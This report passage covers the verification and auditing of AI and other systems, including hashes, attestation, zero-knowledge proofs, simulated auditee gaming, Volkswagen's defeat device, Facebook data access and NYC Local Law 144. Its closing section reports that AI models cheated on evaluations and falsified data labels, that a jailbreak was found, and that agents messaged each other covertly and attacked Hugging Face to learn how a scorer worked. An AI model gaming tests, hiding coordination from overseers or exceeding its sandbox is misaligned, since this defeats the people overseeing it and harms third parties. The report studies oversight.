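1. Before the audit, the company runs the weight files through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches the first one's string.
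2. The company publishes the string, and the auditor recomputes it from the files it receives.
3. After the audit, an inspector repeats the calculation on the files the company is using.

The string commits the company only to the files used to compute it. For a chatbot, these should include more than the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a scheme that also covers number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. A harmless update changes the string as much as a harmful one, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not what.

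A plain hash is quick to compute, but the commitments that cryptographic proofs need take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model.

A published string also doesn't show whether the company uses those files to answer the public. An auditor that holds the weights can check this with fairly little computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider attach a compact summary of the model's internal values to its output, at 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the summary. In the paper's tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Song objects that customers of a closed model can't do this because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt,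 but an auditor with white-box access could have both.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on the chip to report which code and model it is running. The company loads the model into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and weights and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. A user checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with the one from the audit.

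Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. They considered attestation the most robust defence against model substitution.

Attestation shifts trust from the AI company to the chip manufacturer, whose keys and firmware have to be sound. Song adds that it ties the scheme to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The fingerprint is meaningful only if someone has inspected the software it covers. Attesting one server does not verify any other, so users would need an attestation tied to their own connection.

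### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a committed model produced a given answer without relying on the hardware. It works roughly like this:

1. The company rewrites the model as exact integer arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results differ slightly from one machine to another.
2. It publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. It answers the prompt and records every intermediate value.
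4. It encodes those values as polynomials, and the proof checks the required relations between them at random points. Different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false step almost certainly shows up.
5. Anyone can verify the proof without the weights.

If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs for a whole evaluation, to show that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a dataset. The company could then prove that its answers to the public came from the same weights. Neither proof would show that the dataset was representative.

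The computation needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve's possible uses include consumer products, internal security and verifying limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic has since released the code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival that runs on a single GPU. The table's figures for the older zkLLM, and for a lighter method that commits to the whole computation but opens only parts of it, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

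| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One full run | 388 s | 183 kB |
| Lighter method | Llama-2-7B | Sampled parts of one run | About 6 ms | 3.4 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7B) | The next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
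| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Sampled parts of one response | 450 s | 8 MiB |

These times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs. They are far longer without a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on 32 processor threads. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times what an efficient server needs to process the same text as input.

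These proofs have gaps. Sable proves the output of an integer version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version's most likely next token matches the ordinary model's only 86.3% of the time, so if the auditor tested the ordinary version, the proof is about a slightly different system. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg's comparison, it does not check the random choice of words or detect when the company has cut a reply short.

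Song's system leaves the company's ordinary software unmodified and checks random samples of the computation afterwards, but it lets some cheating pass. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

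Each of these proofs covers a single response, so none shows that all users get the audited model. But users could detect substitution without a proof for every response. If a company substitutes 10% of its answers and must prove any past answer that a user picks at random, 29 requests give a 95% chance of picking at least one substituted answer. At Sable's price, those requests would cost less than $2 in total. A refusal would have to count as a failure, though, and the company has a strong incentive to blame a missing proof on a technical fault.

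### Auditing the same company again and again

Some laws require repeated audits, which give the company time to adapt. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate this as a game over 12 six-month cycles. The auditor moves first by committing to a policy, and the company responds. In every cycle, the company reports a fairness measure between 0 and 1 and the number of records behind it, either 100 or 1,000. The true value moves a little at random. When the auditor checks a cycle, it learns the true value and flags the report if

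|reported − true| > 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the reported value and n is the number of records. Around r = 0.5, the auditor overlooks errors of up to 3.1 points if the company used 1,000 records and up to 9.8 points if it used 100.

The simulated company has several ways to exploit this:

- Delay: it reports the value from two cycles ago.
- Drift: it adds 5 points to every report, as a company might by settling on a favourable reading of an ambiguous measure.
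- Cherry-picking: it draws five plausible estimates each cycle and reports the highest.
- Attrition: when the true value falls below 0.40, it cuts the sample from 1,000 records to 100 and adds 5 points.
- Off-audit drift: it adds 5 points only in cycles that it knows the auditor will skip.

The table shows how many cycles pass before the auditor catches the company under three policies. Under the periodic policy, the auditor checks every third cycle. The minimum-sample policy keeps that schedule and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 records. Under the escalating policy, the auditor checks every fourth cycle until a check finds a gap above 4 points, then checks every cycle.

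| Company's strategy | Periodic | Periodic with minimum sample | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attrition | Never | 2 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never |

Periodic audits detected cherry-picking after 2.7 cycles on average, or 4.2 if the auditor used a stricter threshold to account for running several checks. Detecting delay took 6.4 cycles. The true value typically drifts by about 2.8 points over two cycles, just inside the 3.1-point limit, so an audit detects a stale figure only after an unusually large change. Delay would benefit a company more if its system were steadily getting worse.

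Attrition works because the auditor tolerates larger errors in smaller samples. The auditor would catch the 5-point lie in a sample of 1,000 records, but it falls well within the margin allowed for 100. Checking every cycle would not help, since the company could shrink the sample each time. Requiring a minimum sample does help, though a company that reported exactly 500 records could still hide about 4.4 points. The requirement would also penalise small companies that honestly have fewer records.

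Burnat and Davidson also weight each misstatement by the number of people it affects. Under periodic audits, drift scores 400 for people whose records went into reports that nobody checked. Attrition scores 39 on that measure, but 534 for people whom the company left out of its reports. The minimum-sample policy catches the company but doesn't lower the 534, because flagging the company doesn't recover the missing records.

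Off-audit drift beats every policy because the company knows the schedule, even the supposedly random one. Burnat and Davidson expect secret audit dates to weaken it, but did not simulate them. By a simple estimate, if the auditor secretly picks 4 of the 12 cycles, a company that lies by 5 points in one full-sample cycle escapes 67% of the time, and one that lies in three escapes 25% of the time. Keeping the dates secret requires nothing extra of the auditor, so it seems the obvious change.

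The model assumes that an audit always reveals the true value, which favors the auditor. Burnat and Davidson set the parameters from published studies of social media platforms' moderation reports, but they wrote the cheating strategies themselves, and their simulated company never pays a penalty or changes strategy after a flag.

### Metrics that rewording cannot improve

A regulator can stop a company from choosing among definitions by publishing a single metric, but the company can then game that metric. A companion paper, *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), considers a video or social media platform that must keep the average "harmfulness" score of its recommendations below a limit, with scores assigned by an automatic detector. If the detector gives a harmful post 0.95 and a paraphrase of it 0.15, the platform can pass by showing the paraphrase, without benefiting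 the people who see it.

Their remedy is to publish groups of items that mean the same thing, such as four ways of stating hatred of women, and to give each item the highest score that any member of its group receives. Swapping one version for another then changes nothing. They prove that these are the lowest scores that are equal within each group and never below the detector's own. They also prove a limit on harm:

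harmful share of recommendations ≤ average score / α

To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. With α = 0.85 and a limit of 0.20 on the average score, at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of recommendations can be harmful. With raw scores, the auditor has to use the lowest score of any harmful item. If that is 0.10, the bound is 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which doesn't limit the share of harmful recommendations.

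In 500 simulated catalogues with the limit at 0.20, a platform that maximised its own benefit showed only harmful content under the raw metric. Under the repaired metric, the harmful share averaged 11.6%. The share was 26.6% when the repair used each group's average score instead of its highest. The repair reduced the platform's benefit, a stand-in for something like watch time, from 0.887 to 0.684, so platforms would have a reason to resist it.

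The guarantee depends on the groups. Burnat and Davidson built their catalogues so that α was never below 0.75 and every group was correctly labelled. If the detector misses every version of some harmful post, α is close to zero and the limit is useless. A single harmful item labelled harmless can also defeat the guarantee, because the platform can recommend that item to everyone, so Burnat and Davidson warn against relying on the labels' average accuracy. The proof also does not cover new wordings outside the published groups, or a platform that lobbies the regulator over how to draw the groups.

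## Documented cases at platforms, employers and Volkswagen

The companies in the simulations cheated because researchers had programmed them to. Real companies seldom leave such clear evidence of cheating, but Volkswagen did. It pleaded guilty over cars whose software was designed to pass emissions tests in the laboratory while letting the cars pollute on the road. The best-known cases at Facebook and among New York employers are harder to interpret, because delay, error, privacy law or a narrow reading of the rules could explain most of the problems researchers encountered.

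### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the United States, a new car model has to pass a laboratory emissions test before it goes on sale. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments sample its exhaust. Manufacturers know the schedule in advance, which makes the test fair between them but also lets them program a car's computer to recognise it.

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars from the 2009 to 2016 model years with software that detected emissions tests. The signals it used included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015. The steering wheel was a useful signal because a car being tested on rollers can run for miles without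 anyone turning it. When the readings matched a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on, and in normal driving it turned them down. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars with 2-litre engines then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

Repeating the EPA's laboratory test could not have exposed the software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within it. Both Volkswagens passed in a Californian laboratory. They used different technologies to clean their exhaust, so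 a fault in one component was an unlikely explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits these measurements with prompting the official investigation.

For over a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the readings. It recalled cars for a software update, but when California tested them afterwards, they still polluted far too much on the road. The regulators then said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it could explain why. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only then, in September 2015, and the admission was incomplete. In November the EPA issued a second notice, about 3-litre engines from the 2014 to 2016 model years. Seventeen days later, Volkswagen officials told the agency that every 3-litre diesel the company had sold in the US since 2009 had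 a defeat device too.

Volkswagen's deception was intentional. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing goods with false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. This $4.3 billion was in addition to $17.5 billion from earlier settlements, according to Arab News' *VW pleads guilty, to pay $4.3bn in ‘dieselgate’* (2017).

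Together these sums come to about $37,000 per car. A company that put its chance of getting caught at 10% would have expected to lose only about $3,700 per car, which might well be less than it stood to gain from selling cars it could not otherwise have sold. The scheme ran for years despite the risk of such large penalties, presumably because the people behind it thought they were unlikely to be caught.

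The road test was like comparing an audit interface with the public service. The West Virginia team did not need Volkswagen's permission, its source code or any suspicion of fraud, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Auditors can test a chatbot or a shopping site in a similar way from an ordinary account, but they usually can't do this with a hiring tool because employers, not applicants, see the scores.

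Within a week of the first notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would start screening for defeat devices and might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. Software can recognise a published driving schedule far more easily than an unannounced test.

### Facebook and Social Science One

Facebook agreed to open some of its records to academics in April 2018, a few weeks after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, set up an organisation called Social Science One to run the scheme. Facebook promised data on the web links that people shared and saw, and gave up any right to approve the findings. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, so that the academics didn't depend on Facebook for money.

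The main dataset arrived in February 2020, nearly two years later. By then the foundations had threatened to pull out, and Social Science One's European advisers had publicly complained that researchers still had nothing close to adequate access. Facebook said it needed the time to protect users' privacy. The Cambridge Analytica affair had just shown that the risk was real, and the released counts included random noise to prevent anyone from identifying individuals, but a company that wanted to delay scrutiny would also have cited privacy.

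The Social Science One data also turned out to be wrong. In August 2021, Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed posts in the US. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the report with the Social Science One data and found that they did not match. Facebook had given researchers data that left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not classify. It apologised to the researchers, blamed a technical error and said it would correct the data. Some researchers had already spent many months on analyses that they had to redo or abandon.

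Godinot and colleagues list the delays and the errors among the practical obstacles to trustworthy audits, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the faulty data as a discrepancy between what a platform showed its auditors and what happened on the platform. Neither paper shows that Facebook meant to mislead anyone. The direction of the error is evidence against intent, because leaving out people with no clear politics would tend to make Facebook's users look more partisan than they were, which is not the impression Facebook wanted to give.

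The researchers were less concerned about the cause than about being unable to find the error from the dataset alone. A file missing half of the country's users is hard to distinguish from a complete one when the company also supplies the only description of what it should contain. Giglietto found the problem because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures.

### The 2020 election study

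Facebook's next collaboration gave outside academics more control. For the 2020 US presidential election, the company let a team led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University design experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Facebook paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. The company could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

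One experiment tested the algorithm that ranks posts in a user's feed. From late September to late December 2020, some users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. *Science* published the results in July 2023. Removing the ranking did not measurably change users' political attitudes, and they saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta (Facebook's name since 2021), said the project's first papers added to evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

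However, Facebook changed the ranking partway through the experiment, introducing emergency measures around election day in early November to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In September 2024, *Science* published a letter by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues, who estimated that these measures had cut the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by roughly a quarter. The control group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than the algorithm would normally have shown. Because the experiment partly measured a temporary fix, it didn't establish that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, though readers could easily have concluded that it does.

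The experiment still shows what happened to its participants in those three months. But the letter weakens the case for applying the results to Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary year, which is what most readers care about.

Godinot and colleagues say the algorithm changed without notice during the study, which is a little harsh on Facebook because it had told reporters in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps to limit election misinformation. Facebook also had a good reason to act that was unrelated to the research, and few people would want a platform to let false fraud claims spread to keep an experiment's conditions stable. No evidence has emerged that it made the changes to influence the study. But researchers can't learn from a general press announcement which settings changed on which day, or by how much. A duty to log changes and report them to the auditor would have required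 little work from Facebook and left it free to respond to the emergency.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could write what they liked about the data, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the systems behind it worked.

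### Auditors whom Facebook had not invited

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook without such an agreement. Their project, the Ad Observatory, relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the ads each volunteer saw on Facebook and Facebook's stated reasons for showing them. The data let them check Facebook's public archive, the Ad Library, which left out much of the information about whom advertisers were targeting and missed some political ads.

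In October 2020, less than three weeks before the election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they shut down the extension and delete what it had collected. They refused. In August 2021 the company disabled their personal accounts, which also cut off their access to the Ad Library's data tools.

Facebook cited privacy and its terms of service, which ban automated data collection. It said the extension gathered information about people who had not agreed to take part, such as the names of accounts that had posted ads. It also said that a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to enforce its rules. The researchers answered that the names belonged to advertisers, whose ads were public. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts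 or information about users' friends.

Within days, Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required it to close the accounts. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, then noted the concession in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg and added that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook announced that it meant to stop the data collection, but its motive is less clear. It had a recent record of leaking data, which gave it grounds to be strict about extensions, and making an exception for one team would have invited requests from others. However, the researchers had let anyone check the privacy claim by reading the extension's code, and the legal duty that Facebook cited did not exist. Those two facts seem to weaken the privacy argument without refuting it. Researchers in the European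 Union now have more legal protection, and regulators there have acted against X over researchers' access to its data.

A more recent case is closer to Volkswagen's method. Reuters reported in 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta had worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using to search the Ad Library for scam ads. According to Godinot and colleagues, Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The regulators then found few scams and held off on stricter rules, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying all its advertisers.

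Meta's deletions were real and it faked nothing in the Ad Library, so people in Japan presumably saw fewer of those particular scams. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample to judge how common scam ads were across the platform, and by cleaning up only that sample, Meta made it useless for that purpose. Unlike the Social Science One errors, this took repeated, deliberate effort aimed at the auditor's queries. No court has ruled on it, though, so the evidence of intent is weaker than a guilty plea. Regulators could easily have protected themselves by varying their search terms or by drawing a random sample of ads that Meta could not predict.

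### HireVue's press release

A company can also claim that an audit showed more than it did, without interfering with the auditor's work. HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and assess job candidates. After critics said that its algorithms were biased, it hired ORCAA, an audit firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

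ORCAA had reviewed one HireVue hiring test, for early-career candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* describes how ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and outside fairness experts about their concerns. ORCAA did not examine the algorithm's code or training data. Several news outlets accused HireVue of presenting the audit as a verdict on its products in general. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that sells bias monitoring, told The Markup that turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field.

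HireVue replied that the press release had stated the scope and that anyone could read the report. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had been open to any kind of audit and had put no limits on ORCAA's access. She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that the two sides chose one that had a lot in common with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment.

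Only one party to the contract has explained who narrowed the scope, and outsiders cannot check that account. In the pymetrics audit, the auditors published the contract. Nothing suggests that HireVue deceived the auditors. If the press release misled people, it did so by emphasizing a broad-sounding sentence that readers were unlikely to check against what the auditors had examined. An auditor can guard against this by insisting that any public quotation state the audit's scope in the same sentence.

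Unlike HireVue, some companies decide not to commission an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared she would find a problem the company could not fix, and the company could then no longer claim ignorance. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another audit firm, said she had declined jobs where the company demanded to review the audit before its release. While audits remain voluntary, the published ones come disproportionately from companies that expected to do well or that found an auditor willing to accept their terms.

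### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it each year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that heavily favours one group, provided the employer publishes the figures.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a human recruiter's. Two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each says its managers make decisions.

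Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published an audit or notice. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of those that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, plus large internship providers and firms already known to have posted audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

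| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

It is tempting to read the table as showing that 95% of employers broke the law, but it doesn't. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document:

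1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
6. It sends notices to candidates by email or post instead of putting them online.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere that is hard to find.

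The first and sixth reasons are lawful, and the third is lawful if the employer has read the rules correctly. The second, fourth and fifth are breaches if the employer is using the tool in the meantime. Whether the seventh is lawful depends on how hard the page is to find, since the law requires a "clear and conspicuous" posting. An outsider cannot tell from a careers page which reason applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

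Consumer Reports, a non-profit that took part in the study, emailed the employers to ask. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law changed that employer's behaviour without leaving an audit as evidence.

The published results were mostly favourable. Between them, the 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 ratios of one group's success rate to another's, and only nine were below four-fifths. Wright and colleagues thought employers with bad results might have withheld them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a company's lawyers may advise that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing figures that a rejected candidate could use in court. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation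 per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. Their calculation assumes one violation a day, but the law does not specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts separately.

In a larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% included at least one ratio below four-fifths. The two findings are compatible because the 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will include one. Employers could still be withholding bad audits, since both collections contain only audits that somebody chose to post.

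Applicants may not learn much about a particular employer from the audit it posts. The law lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were reading. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue tools. This is probably legal, but the pooled average could hide the results of a company with a skewed applicant pool or an unusually high cut-off score. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by one from 2024, even though the law requires an employer that still uses its tool to have it audited again within a year.

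### The official review of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise they lacked.

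The department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as members of the public, 75% of their calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Few applicants would know to complain anyway, since they cannot see whether a tool rejected them. A low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how many employers comply.

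Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out the HireVue audits with the repeated results, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. By their account, DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to depend on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected proposals to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

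Those refusals cast doubt on the claim that non-compliance is not widespread, because the department was declining to do the work that would test it. Even the Comptroller's count of 17 comes from a favourable group, 32 companies on lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The group therefore excluded any employer that used a tool and published nothing, which is the more serious offence.

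The sources also disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive investigations but the department rarely conducts them. Both could be partly right, since an official can look at public websites without special powers but needs them to demand a company's internal records.

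Enforcement may soon change. The department's new commissioner is Samuel Levine, the former FTC official who wrote to Zuckerberg about the Ad Observatory. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms gain from such warnings, but the department has kept p in the earlier inequality close to zero, so even a modest programme of inspections would raise it.

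### How the known cases came to light

In nearly all of these cases, someone found a second source of information that the company did not control or had not thought to reconcile with the first. The West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road, Giglietto used Facebook's own report on popular posts, and Reuters used internal documents. The Comptroller's staff repeated the department's work. None of them needed the mathematical methods that rely on hidden queries or secret samples, though those methods could have helped the Japanese regulators.

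This skews the record toward manipulation that an outsider could stumble on, and hardly any of the cases involve the kinds that leave nothing to compare. They include no well-documented example of a company choosing flattering records for a private audit and going undetected for years, because the auditor would have filed a clean report.

For the same reason, nobody can estimate the rate of manipulation from a handful of known cases. Five exposed manipulations might mean five or six in total if outsiders catch 90% of them, or 500 if they catch 1%. Volkswagen's software was in cars on American roads from the 2009 model year, and those cars passed the official tests for years before anyone measured their exhaust outside a laboratory.

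## Documented cases at developers of advanced AI models

Developers of advanced AI models often invite outside auditors, usually called evaluators, to test a model shortly before its release. Three organisations do much of this work and publish some details of the access they had: METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do; Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Those details show several audits with too little time or information, and at least one outright refusal, but very little deceit by companies. Evaluators want to be invited back, so their accounts may be too favourable to the companies. The clearest case of a developer gaming an outside test involved Meta's Llama 4 on a public leaderboard.

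### Access before release

METR had fairly generous access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR still couldn't get the measurement it wanted of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400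 hours. The model's behaviour caused this problem, and more access might not have solved it.

OpenAI had more control over METR's report than over its testing. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that the review was only meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers have to take METR's word that OpenAI didn't use this power, because the published text wouldn't show that a conclusion had been blocked.

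Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its evaluations, including three days of testing in 2026 on a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing period was so short and the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. In February, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. More auditors should be willing to decline, since a company can't advertise a clean result that its auditor refuses to give.

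AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 had a different problem, because the safeguards changed. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way for users to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI was unable to verify the final configuration properly. The public therefore has mostly OpenAI's word that the new safeguards work. Companies should fix the flaws that auditors find, but the fixes need testing too, and an access agreement could easily reserve a day or two for that.

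These cases involve limited access, and the closest to obstruction was in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first submitting it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that similar US organisations did get access and that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the refusal. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

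Anthropic let American organisations test Mythos 5.1, so a general fear of outside scrutiny doesn't explain the refusal well. Some observers suspected protectionism. AISI lost access that had recently been unusually deep. In August it had written that, as a "trusted testing partner", it could switch off developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to see what a model could really do. A company can withdraw this kind of voluntary access at any time, without deceiving anyone.

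### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of an outside audit at an AI developer concerns an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular vulnerability. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the assigned vulnerability, and agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

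OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

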